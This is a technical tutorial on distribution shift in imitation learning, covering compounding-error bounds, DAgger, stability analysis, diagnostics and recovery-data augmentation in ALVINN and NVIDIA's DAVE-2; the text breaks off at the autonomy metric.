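# Practical remedies for distribution shift in imitation learning

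## Why a cloned policy drifts off course

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task from recordings of someone performing it. It suits tasks that people can easily show but struggle to write down as rules, such as driving a car or handling objects with a robot arm. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a computer records what an expert (a person or another program) observes and does during the task. Supervised learning then uses these pairs of observations and actions to fit a policy, called the clone, that takes an observation and returns an action.

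In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained an early cloned policy to steer NavLab, a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. He drove it, collected coarse camera images with the matching steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses this work to explain how imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning. Misreading a handwritten digit doesn't affect which digit a program receives next, but a clone's steering error changes the next image of the road it receives.

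Training does not take this into account. It searches a class of policies Π for the one with the smallest average loss on the expert's states:

π̂ = the π in Π that minimises E[ℓ(s, π)], where s comes from the states the expert visits.

The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action in state s is from the expert's. For a choice such as "left" or "right", it may be the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree. For a steering angle, it is usually the squared difference. When the clone is in use, its performance depends on the same average taken over the states it visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this average is much harder to minimise, because the states depend on the policy and can be found only by running it. The difference between the states in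 the recordings and the states the clone reaches is called covariate shift.

### A car in its lane

Suppose a careful driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane for an hour. Nearly every recorded image shows the road from the centre. A clone trained on these images steers well there but, like any fitted predictor, sometimes steers slightly wrong. The car moves a little to one side, and the camera view no longer resembles most of the training images. The clone is therefore more likely to make another error, which may take the car closer to the edge, where even fewer training images resemble what the camera sees.

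Adding more of the same data does not fix this. Ross and colleagues tested a linear steering policy in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that karts can fall off. The number of falls did not go down as they added laps by the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and contained almost no recoveries from mistakes. According to Bagnell, plain supervised learning fails three or four times per lap in this game. He also rules out an inadequate model and overfitting as causes, since a linear predictor was adequate for the steering and its error on held-out images was close to its training error.

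Ross and colleagues also tested a second game, Super Mario Bros., where the missing data was easier to see. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings never showed Mario pressed against one. The clone often ended up in that position and stayed there.

Two quantities keep the fit apart from the driving. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, define both for a system whose state xₜ and action uₜ determine the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). On-expert error is the clone's squared prediction error on the demonstrations, summed over a task of T steps:

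J_demo = E[ Σₜ ‖π̂(xₜ) − uₜ‖² ].

Trajectory error compares two runs from the same start, one by the expert (xₜ, uₜ) and one by the clone (x̂ₜ, ûₜ):

J_traj = E[ Σₜ min{1, ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + ‖ûₜ − uₜ‖²} ].

The cap at 1 keeps a few disastrous runs from dominating the average. An engineer can estimate J_demo from held-out recordings, but estimating J_traj requires rollouts, which are runs in the world or a simulator where the clone's own actions determine what it observes next. In compounding error, each mistake makes later ones larger or more likely, so trajectory error grows with the length of the task.

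### Where the square comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classical estimate of the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. If the clone's mistakes did no lasting harm, they would add about εT to the cost of a T-step task, but Ross and Bagnell proved that they can add on the order of εT².

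The square takes only a few lines:

1. Until its first mistake the clone is still on the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε.
2. A mistake at step t can spoil that step and all those after it, T − t + 1 steps in total, at a cost of at most 1 each.
3. Adding up over all the steps gives ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than εT².

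Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this worst case. The estimate is also tight, in the sense that problems exist where the cost really does grow with the square. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

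T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 100 items, this comes to about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

Mistakes often do less damage in real tasks, because one mistake need not spoil everything after it. Bagnell advises reading T as an effective horizon, which is how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A driver who drifts and recentres within two seconds has a short effective horizon even on a long journey.

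### Labelling the clone's own states

A direct way to address the clone's visits to unlabeled states is to label those states. For a short task, one could train a separate policy for each step by running the policies already learned for the earlier steps, then having the expert take over and recording what the expert does next. Each policy then trains on the kind of state it will encounter. This is impractical for long tasks because a thousand steps would require training a thousand policies one after the other.

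DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the practical version that Ross and colleagues proposed. It goes as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first clone on the recordings.
2. Run the clone and save the states that it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new clone on the whole.
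5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the clone that does best on validation.

In the driving game, the expert supplies a steering angle for each image while the clone steers. The computer records the expert's angles but does not execute them, so the expert labels the situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to. A variant lets the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds, when a poor clone might fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

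The gain depends on whether the expert could recover from the clone's mistakes. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the clone acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u, and only when the clone disagrees with the expert at that step. If the clone disagrees with probability ε *on its own states*, then T such moves add at most uTε in expectation. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and this bound grows linearly with T. When one wrong action can ruin the whole task, as at a cliff edge, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

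DAgger guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the clones comes within about uTε of the expert, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on the pooled data. The guarantee therefore depends on some policy being able to fit that data, and the proof also assumes a well-behaved loss or a suitable online learning method. Bagnell reports that the procedure works well in practice where those assumptions do not formally hold.

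Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the floating track, each adding one lap of labels, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method of theirs that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

The expert must spend time providing about 20,000 labels for a single track, and on a real road each round would also put a partly trained policy in control of a car.

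### What changes when actions are discrete

For more than a decade, the contrast between εT² and uTε was the standard argument for involving the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this argument overstates the case against plain cloning. They studied the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), which is also used to train language models. It penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action a.

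Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, and let p be the chance that the clone departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run. With probability 1 − p, the clone reproduces the run exactly and loses nothing. Otherwise it loses at most R, the range of the total reward, so its expected loss is at most Rp. The classical argument bounds p by multiplying an error rate per step by T, the number of steps. Foster and colleagues bound the error over the whole run directly. With n recorded runs, their bound is on the order of log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, with no factor of T.

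If the only reward is a single point for success, the bound does not depend on the length of the task. If the task gives up to one point per step, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T². Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, querying the expert interactively cannot improve on this.

Avoiding quadratic error growth depends largely on two conditions. The policy must use the same parameters at every time step, since a separate policy for each step would make log|Π| grow with T and restore the quadratic growth. The clone must also be able to represent the expert's policy. Bagnell had already called that kind of assumption generally far too strict, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes quadratically compounding errors as a continuing problem for behaviour cloning when the assumption fails.

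When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm or a steering wheel, a more basic obstacle is that the clone almost never matches the expert exactly. If the expert turns the wheel by 2.00 degrees and the clone by 2.01, the 0-1 loss records a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the learner must estimate a smoothly varying function on the interval from 0 to 1. From n noiseless samples, it can get within about 1/n of the function on average, yet the expected 0-1 loss stays at 1 however large n becomes. In the argument above, p is then 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Rounding the angles into bins restores exact matches but leaves a rounding error, which can itself compound.

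With continuous actions, a cloned policy is always slightly wrong, so how far it drifts depends on how the system responds to small errors.

### Stability

A system is open-loop stable if the effect of a disturbance dies out even when no policy reacts to it. A car with its steering wheel held fixed is not open-loop stable, because a gust that turns it by one degree sends it steadily out of its lane. A robot arm that receives target positions is usually close to open-loop stable. A fast controller beneath the learned policy pulls the hand towards the commanded position, so the effect of a knock to the hand fades even if the policy doesn't react. The objects on the table are a borderline case, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a plain-language account of their paper, because a cup that the hand nudges aside stays where it is.

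A system and a policy are closed-loop stable if *together* they make the effect of a disturbance die out, as a car and an attentive driver do.

Zhang and colleagues use a strong version of this idea, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take any two runs of the same system, with states xₜ and x′ₜ and actions uₜ and u′ₜ. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, at every step t,

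‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ ≤ C ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, where k runs from 1 to t − 1.

The first term is the remaining effect of a difference in starting points. The second sums the differences in action, giving older ones less weight. C sets how strongly the state responds to an error, and ρ how much of the effect carries over from one step to the next. If the actions never differ by more than ε, the second term never exceeds Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the run. The formula for closed-loop stability is the same, except that u stands for whatever is added to the policy's chosen action.

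A system with a single number for its state shows how much turns on this. Let e be the clone's distance from the expert's path. At each step the system multiplies the existing deviation by λ, and the clone adds a constant error ε, which here is a size and not a probability:

eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + ε, starting from zero.

After n steps the deviation is ε(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ), or simply nε when λ = 1.

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
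|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5ε | 10ε | 15.9ε |
| 50 | 9.9ε | 50ε | 1,164ε |
| 100 | 10ε | 100ε | 137,796ε |

If ε is one centimetre of sideways drift, then after 50 steps the car is about 10 centimetres off its line in the first case, half a metre off in the second and, in theory, more than 11 metres off in the third. In the middle column, the deviations at successive steps are ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, so their sum over T steps is εT(T + 1)/2, which again grows with the square of T. The right-hand column grows faster than any power of T. The classical bound avoids such large numbers only because it caps the cost of a step at 1.

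A better fit that halves ε also halves the deviation at every step in every column, but how much this helps varies greatly between columns. With λ = 1.1, the car still reaches any given large deviation, just about seven steps later.

The constant ε flatters the clone, since a clone usually errs more as it moves away from the demonstrations. Suppose that the expert's corrections give λ = 0.9, and that the clone's error is ε plus 0.2 times its current deviation. Then

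eₜ₊₁ = 0.9eₜ + ε + 0.2eₜ = 1.1eₜ + ε,

and a system that was stable under the expert is unstable under the clone. On the expert's own path, where e = 0, the extra term vanishes, so on-expert error gives no warning of it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the clone keeps the system closed-loop stable, and the cost of a step changes no faster than the state and action do, then the clone's extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of its prediction error on the expert's states, whatever the length of the task. The error here is the sum of the distances between the clone's actions and the expert's, not squared as they are in J_demo. The multiple is C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ), where L is the most that the clone's action can change per unit of change in the state. However, a clone trained on recordings of a stable expert may not be stable, and they also construct problems in which the error of any smooth,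 deterministic clone can grow exponentially.

The simpler remedies act at different points in this process. Recovery demonstrations, and disturbances injected while the expert works, change the data by adding off-course states together with the actions that lead back. This reduces the error that grows with deviation. Regularisation changes the policy by limiting how sharply its output varies with the state. Predicting several actions at once also changes the policy, so that the clone reacts less often to its own mistakes. Adding past observations changes the inputs. These observations can supply what a single image lacks, such as speed, but they also make it easy for a clone to score well in training by repeating the previous action.

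## Finding out how errors grow and which remedy can help

A clone that fails in use may have fitted the expert badly, or it may have fitted well and then drifted into states missing from the recordings. Recovery demonstrations do little for a bad fit, and a larger network may do little for drift. To help tell these cases apart, one can compare the clone's loss on the expert's states with its loss on the states it reaches itself, and push the running system off course to see whether it comes back.

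### Splitting the loss

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, a paper on disturbing the expert during data collection, split the clone's loss in use into two parts. Let J be the loss between the clone's actions and the expert's, summed over a run. Then

E[J on the clone's runs] = E[J on the expert's runs] + shift,

where the shift is simply the difference between the two averages. Measuring it requires an expert who can give the right action for any state that the clone reaches:

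1. Set some demonstrations aside before training, and compute the clone's average loss per step on them.
2. Run the clone from similar starting points and save every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert for an action in each saved state, without executing it, and compute the average loss there.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

The demonstrations in step 1 must be held out from the clone's training data, or overfitting will look like shift. Plotting both losses against the time step also helps. A gap between them that widens during the run points to compounding error, whereas a gap at the first step means the test runs start in different states from the recorded ones.

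Suppose a lane-keeping clone's average error is 0.5 degrees on held-out recordings and 3 degrees on its own runs. Distribution shift accounts for the 2.5-degree difference, so most of the error arises in states that the recordings cover poorly. However, a better fit on the expert's states reduces both parts of the error, because it also reduces the drift.

Laskey and colleagues measured both losses on four simulated locomotion tasks (Walker, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid). Their expert was a neural network, so they could query it in any state. As they added demonstrations, the two losses converged in all four tasks with DAgger or with noise injected into the expert's actions, and converged more slowly with plain cloning. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert and could in principle have copied it exactly, so the shift came from limited data rather than too small a policy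 class. With noise injection, the expert's runs in this comparison are the disturbed ones, so part of the gap closes because the training data has moved towards the clone's states.

Human experts are harder to query than programs. A driver who labels a recording with steering angles can't feel how the car responds, and Laskey and colleagues note that such labelling can be tedious. The loss also compares actions rather than results. If a car is stuck in a ditch, the policy and the expert may both choose to brake at every remaining step, which gives a failed run a low loss. The success rate is therefore worth reporting alongside the two losses.

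### Pushing the system off course

A perturbation test needs no labels. It displaces the running system by a known amount and measures whether it returns. Like the stability inequality, it compares two runs of the same system:

1. Run the system from a fixed start and record its states and actions.
2. Start again from the same point. At a chosen step, move the system by a known amount, such as 10 centimetres to the side, or add a known disturbance to one action.
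3. Record the distance between the two runs at every later step.
4. Repeat with other directions, sizes and moments, and average over several runs if the system is noisy.

If the distance changes by a roughly constant factor per step, that factor is the n-th root of (distance after n steps ÷ initial distance). An offset that shrinks from 10 centimetres to 1.2 in 20 steps gives a factor of about 0.9. If the offset grows to 67 centimetres instead, the factor is about 1.1. These match the stable and unstable values of λ in the earlier example.

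The result depends on what chooses the actions after the push, so the test is worth running in three ways:

| After the push | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Replay the recorded actions without reacting | Whether the system is open-loop stable |
| Let the expert take over | Whether recovery is possible, and how fast |
| Let the clone continue | Whether the clone and the system are closed-loop stable |

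If the expert recovers and the clone does not, recovery is possible but the clone hasn't learned how to do it. If even replaying recorded actions without feedback returns the system to the path and the clone does not, the clone's reactions are keeping the system off course, and reacting less often may help.

Because the inequality must hold for every pair of runs, a failed test shows that the system is unstable, but a passed test does not prove that it is stable. Small pushes may fade while larger ones grow, and a system may be stable in every direction except one. The pushes should therefore include directions that the demonstrations never explore. For a physical robot, it is safer to start in simulation or with very small pushes.

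### Why held-out error is a poor guide to driving

Prediction error on held-out recordings is much easier to measure. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well it predicts driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, varying the data, the network and the training procedure. The expert program supplied the throttle and brake. In each driving test, the success rate was the share of 25 trips to a goal that the model completed.

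They then correlated the success rate with different measures of prediction error in a town and weather absent from training, using only the half of the models with the lowest error on each measure. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Error measure | Validation data | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera, undisturbed expert | 0.39 |
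| Squared error | Front camera, noise added to the expert's actions | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera, undisturbed expert | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right | Front camera, undisturbed expert | 0.65 |
| Error above a set fraction of the expert's angle | Front camera, undisturbed expert | 0.64 |

The largest improvement came from changing the validation data. The side cameras face 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way. A clone that predicts well on those images has learned something about recovering.

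Averages also don't show when errors happen. Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar prediction error and found that one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The failing model made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which barely changed its average. A steady bias to one side is also more dangerous than errors of the same size that alternate between left and right. The researchers tried to account for this by adding up errors over several steps and by weighting them by speed, but neither change improved the correlation.

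In one comparison, an engineer relying on held-out error would have rejected the better training data. Adding noise to the single-camera training data raised the squared error in the new town from 0.0066 to 0.0077, but it also raised the success rate from 4% to 20%. Each test had 25 trips, so the difference is between one success and five, and this pair alone proves little. Across twelve such choices between training options, choosing by lowest squared error gave the best driver six times, and choosing by lowest error relative to the expert's angle did so ten times.

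Later work on harder routes found weaker correlations. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 model variants in CARLA and scored each drive by the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for infractions. The correlation was 0.22 for the left-straight-right measure and 0.56 for the relative error. Their own measure gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain. It reached 0.69 when they estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much the prediction varied, and 0.80 when they used an ensemble of networks instead. But when they drove a small radio-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, the unweighted error of its steering and throttle predictions followed the driving score more closely than their measure did.

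Even within one training run, held-out error can fall while performance in rollouts gets worse, as happened in a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues. Held-out error is still useful for discarding clones that fit badly, but choosing between clones that fit well requires rollouts.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

The damage covariate shift can do depends on whether the clone can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the clone will reach. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) uses these two conditions to distinguish three regimes. It assumes unlimited demonstrations, so the only remaining limits are the policy class and the expert's coverage.

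| Regime | Can the clone represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the clone's states? | Worst-case extra cost | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | None | Plenty of data and a flexible policy |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of TKuε and T²ε | A simulator to find which demonstrations matter most |
| Hard | No | No | On the order of T²ε | Expert labels on the clone's own states |

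Here ε is the clone's error rate on the expert's states, and u is the loss caused by a single wrong action, as in the bound for DAgger. K compares how often the clone and the expert visit each state. If K is 5, the clone visits no state more than five times as often as the expert.

A clone that errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states errs on at most a fraction Kε of the states it visits itself. Each error adds at most u to the cost, so the extra cost over T steps is at most TKuε, which is the Goldilocks bound. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, K = 5 and u = 2, this bound is 10, while the quadratic bound is 1,000, the maximum cost of the whole task. If the clone reaches a state that the expert never visits, K is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

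Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor K without asking the expert for new labels. They run the clone in a simulator, estimate which of the expert's states it visits unusually often, give those demonstrations more weight, and retrain. After several rounds, the policy uses its limited capacity on the states it will meet. This can't work in the hard regime, because reweighting can't add examples that are missing from the data. Recovery demonstrations and noise injection can add them, so they may move a task from the hard regime towards the Goldilocks one.

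Success on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a real task is easy. Spencer and colleagues trained plain clones on seven common control benchmarks, using 25 demonstrations each, and most came close to the expert. On Hopper, for example, the clone scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and don't show the compounding errors of real robots. But Laskey and colleagues had found that plain cloning fell short on Walker and Humanoid when they kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. Cloning an expert on the same simulated body can therefore be easy or difficult, depending on how much data the clone gets.

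### What the system's stability allows

In the easy regime, the error on the expert's states can reach zero. With continuous actions and limited data, a small error usually remains, and its effect depends on stability. Simchowitz and colleagues studied a learner that sees only the expert's trajectories, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and can't experiment with the system.

They began with systems that seem harmless. These systems are stable both in open loop and in closed loop under the expert, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. They also restricted the clone to "simple" policies, whose average action varies smoothly with the state and which add the same randomness, if any, in every state. A standard network that outputs one action is simple in this sense if its output is smooth enough.

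For such systems they constructed families of tasks in which n demonstrations are enough to bring the prediction error on the expert's states down to about n^(−s/k). Here k is the number of dimensions of the function to be learned and s its smoothness. Yet for every learning method that returns a simple policy, some task in the family has an extra cost of at least a constant times

min{1.05ᵀ · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²)}.

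As before, L limits how sharply the clone's action can change with the state, but here the limit applies on average. M limits how sharply that rate can vary. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 131 for a task of 100 steps and more than 17,000 for one of 200. Growth stops at the second term, which is lower for policies that are allowed to react more sharply. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors of this size occur with a fixed probability, not just in extremely rare runs.

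A different training method doesn't avoid this if it returns the same kind of policy. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's goals, as long as neither interacts further with the system. The guarantee of failure is weaker for a wider class of smooth random policies, because the error may stop growing earlier, but it still shrinks more slowly with extra data than the prediction error does.

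If the system is open-loop unstable, no choice of policy prevents exponential error growth in the worst case. The lower bound on error becomes a constant times min{2ᵀ · n^(−s/k), 1}, even for policies that react abruptly, act randomly or remember the whole run. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. In a one-dimensional example, a policy with memory can avoid this growth by observing how the system responds to its first action and adjusting its later ones.

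These two results concern expert data that leaves some directions unexplored. A third result shows that better coverage can rescue plain cloning, *even if the system is open-loop unstable*. The expert must keep the system closed-loop stable, and both policies must be smooth. After the first step, the expert's states must also be spread over a region with no abrupt changes in density. If the prediction error R on those states is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times

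T · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (R + √δ),

where C and ρ are the stability constants of the system under the expert, and δ is the chance that the expert comes close to the edge of the well-covered region. Because R is a sum over all steps, this still allows quadratic growth when the error per step is fixed, but it rules out exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues mention random noise added to the actions as one way to get such data, provided that the actions can move the system in every direction.

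### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

The proof for stable systems uses two systems and two experts. Each expert stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. The recordings look identical in both cases, so the learner can't identify the system from them.

The state has two coordinates, one along the demonstrated path and one sideways. When the expert is near the path, its sideways coordinate is always zero, so the recordings never show how the expert responds to a sideways displacement. Let a be the clone's response per unit of displacement. With one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies a sideways displacement by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second.

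| Clone's response a | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5, as the first expert | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875, as the second expert | 2.375 | 0 |
| −0.3125, halfway between | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

A displacement fades only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. For this, *a* must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second, so no value works for both. Even with the best compromise, the displacement grows more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps unless other parts of the system limit it first.

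Both systems are stable if left alone, but a clone that does nothing fails to imitate the expert. In the first system, the sideways coordinate would grow by itself, but motion along the path pulls it back. The expert's demonstrated actions cancel this pull, so when a clone copies them, the sideways coordinate can grow.

To displace the clone from the path initially, half of the runs start in a separate region where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. From there, the expert moves exactly onto the path. The clone has learned the function with a small error, so it lands slightly to one side, and later steps multiply this displacement.

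Recordings from both sides of the path would show how the two experts' responses differ. Knowing the system would also help, because the learner could then consider only policies that stabilise it, although finding one might take a lot of computation. Action chunks and some less simple policies also avoid the problem in this construction.

These worst-case results prove that difficult systems exist for every method of a given kind. They don't show how common such systems are, or whether a particular car or robot arm is one of them. A perturbation test on the actual machine is better evidence for that decision.

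### Choosing a remedy

If both the loss on the expert's states and the shift are high, improving the fit to the expert's data should come first, because errors in that fit cause every first mistake. Otherwise, the pattern of losses and the policy's response to pushes suggest where to begin. The entries in the last column are starting points and should be checked with new rollouts.

| Symptom | Response to pushes | Remedies to try first |
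|---|---|---|
| High loss on the expert's states, little shift | Expert and clone both recover | More varied demonstrations, a more flexible policy, or missing inputs such as speed |
| Low loss on the expert's states, large shift | Offsets fade under blind replay | Predicting several actions at once, or a smoother policy; then noise injection |
| Low loss on the expert's states, large shift | Offsets grow under blind replay, but the expert corrects them | Noise injection or recovery demonstrations, with short executed chunks |
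| The clone handles slight drift but not larger errors | The expert recovers from both | Recovery demonstrations that start further off course |
| The clone stays stopped or keeps turning, as in copycat behaviour | Any | Limiting what the clone can learn from its past actions and observations |
| Large shift remains after these remedies | The expert recovers from the clone's states | On-policy correction |
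| Rollouts end in states with no way back | Even the expert cannot recover | Lower speed, a stabilising controller beneath the policy, or an earlier safety stop |

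## Adding recovery examples to driving data

Recording a recovery demonstration on a real road means going off course first. A driver could swerve towards the edge of the lane and record only the way back, but this is slow, dangerous near other traffic and limited to the offsets the driver is willing to try. The alternative is to make off-course examples from ordinary recordings. Each example needs an image of the road from a position the car was never in, and the steering that would bring the car back on course.

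### Shifting the image

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), Pomerleau's policy for NavLab, first learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. The scenes took about six hours of computing to draw, and the policy did poorly on real curves that were sharper than the drawn ones. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) replaced the drawings with live training on a human driver's steering. The human's driving lacked examples of recovery, so Pomerleau added shifted copies of each image.

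While the person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer repeated these steps:

1. Take the current camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and the driver's steering direction.
2. Shift the image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the car appears up to 1.75 metres out of place. Pixels near the bottom, which show the nearby road, move further than those near the top.
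3. Change the steering direction for each shifted image to make up for the extra displacement.
4. Put the 15 examples into a store of 200. They replace the ten on which the network has the lowest error and five others chosen at random.
5. Train once on the whole store and start again.

Without the replacement rule in step 4, a long straight stretch would fill the store with similar images, and the network would lose what it had learned about bends. The random replacements also remove examples recorded when the driver steered wrongly.

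After about 50 rounds, or five minutes, the network could steer NavLab along the same road, including parts it had not seen, at up to the vehicle's top speed of 20 miles per hour. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. The 1991 paper has no comparison with a network trained without shifted images, so it doesn't show how much those images contributed. The shifts change only the car's position, although a car that has drifted usually points slightly the wrong way as well.

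### NVIDIA's three cameras

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built on ALVINN with a much larger network, and they added rotations. Their system at the chip maker NVIDIA, DAVE-2, follows this recipe:

1. Mount three cameras behind the windscreen, and record their images together with the driver's steering. Store the steering as a curvature, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite but 1/r is simply zero. Left turns are negative and right turns positive.
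2. Keep only the stretches where the driver stays in a lane. Take ten images per second, and include a higher share of bends.
3. Draw random sideways shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is twice the one measured in human driving.
4. Produce the view from the displaced position by transforming the image from the nearest camera. The left and right cameras supply two of the shifts directly.
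5. Change the steering label to one that would bring the car back to the right position and direction in two seconds.
6. Train the network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the label.

In use, the network receives images from the centre camera only.

The doubled spread in step 3 determines how often large errors appear in the training data. For example, if a human driver's position in the lane varied with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the shifts would have a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, and only about one in 80 would exceed a metre.

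Step 4 is an approximation, because an exact transformation needs the distance to everything in the image, which a single camera does not measure. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. Under this assumption, if a camera h metres above the ground moves sideways by d metres, a point v pixels below the horizon moves by v·d/h pixels. For example, if the camera is 1.5 metres up and moves half a metre, a patch of road 60 pixels below the horizon moves by 20 pixels, and the horizon stays where it is.

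This works for a flat road but distorts anything that stands on it. The foot of a lamp post moves with the road while its top, above the horizon, stays still, so the post appears to lean. Bojarski and colleagues report that such distortions affect cars, poles, trees and buildings and get worse with larger shifts, but they did not find them a big problem for training.

The network could still exploit these distortions. Posts lean only in the transformed images, and they lean more as the shift grows, so a network could learn to judge the car's offset from the lean instead of from the road. It would fit the training data well, but the cue would be missing on a real road, where posts stand upright however far the car has drifted. Side cameras reduce this risk because the transformation then has to cover only the distance to the nearest camera.

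### Working out a steering label

Bojarski and colleagues do not specify the path that returns the car in two seconds, so this calculation is only an illustration. A car drives at 15 metres per second on a straight road, parallel to its lane but 1 metre to the right of the centre. In two seconds it covers L = 30 metres. It returns to the centre along two arcs of equal length and opposite curvature, the first turning it left and the second straightening it.

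1. Over the first 15 metres, an arc of curvature κ moves the car sideways by about κ(L/2)²/2, or κL²/8.
2. The second arc undoes the change in direction and moves the car sideways by the same amount again. The total is κL²/4.
3. Setting this total equal to the offset d gives κ = 4d/L² = 4 × 1/30² ≈ 0.0044 per metre, which is a radius of 225 metres.

The network outputs one steering value per image, so the label for this image is the curvature of the first arc, −0.0044. On a bend, the label is the curvature the driver is steering plus this correction. In a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, the label would be about 0.0020 − 0.0044 = −0.0024, a slight turn to the left.

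The same method covers rotations. If the car also points away from the lane by θ radians, toward the side it has drifted to, the first arc needs a curvature of 4d/L² + 3θ/L. A car in the middle of its lane that points 5 degrees (0.087 radians) off course needs a curvature of 3 × 0.087/30 ≈ 0.0087. That is twice the correction for being a metre off centre, so training only on shifted images, without rotations, leaves out errors that need strong steering.

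The label also depends on speed. At 30 metres per second the car covers 60 metres in two seconds, and correcting the 1-metre offset takes only a quarter of the curvature required at 15 metres per second. A network that receives a single image and no speed reading can only estimate the speed from the kind of road, so its correction will be an average over the speeds in the data.

This calculation doesn't account for other traffic, so the label is the same whether the space to the left is empty or has another car in it. This rarely matters for lane keeping on quiet roads, but in dense traffic the quickest way back to the lane centre may be the wrong action.

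### What the 98% measures

By March 2016 the NVIDIA team had collected about 72 hours of driving data, mostly in New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. They tested the trained network in a simulator and then on the road.

The simulator replays recorded video and transforms each image to match the position to which the network has steered. If the simulated car gets more than 1 metre from the lane centre, this counts as a human intervention, and the car returns to the centre. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds:

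autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

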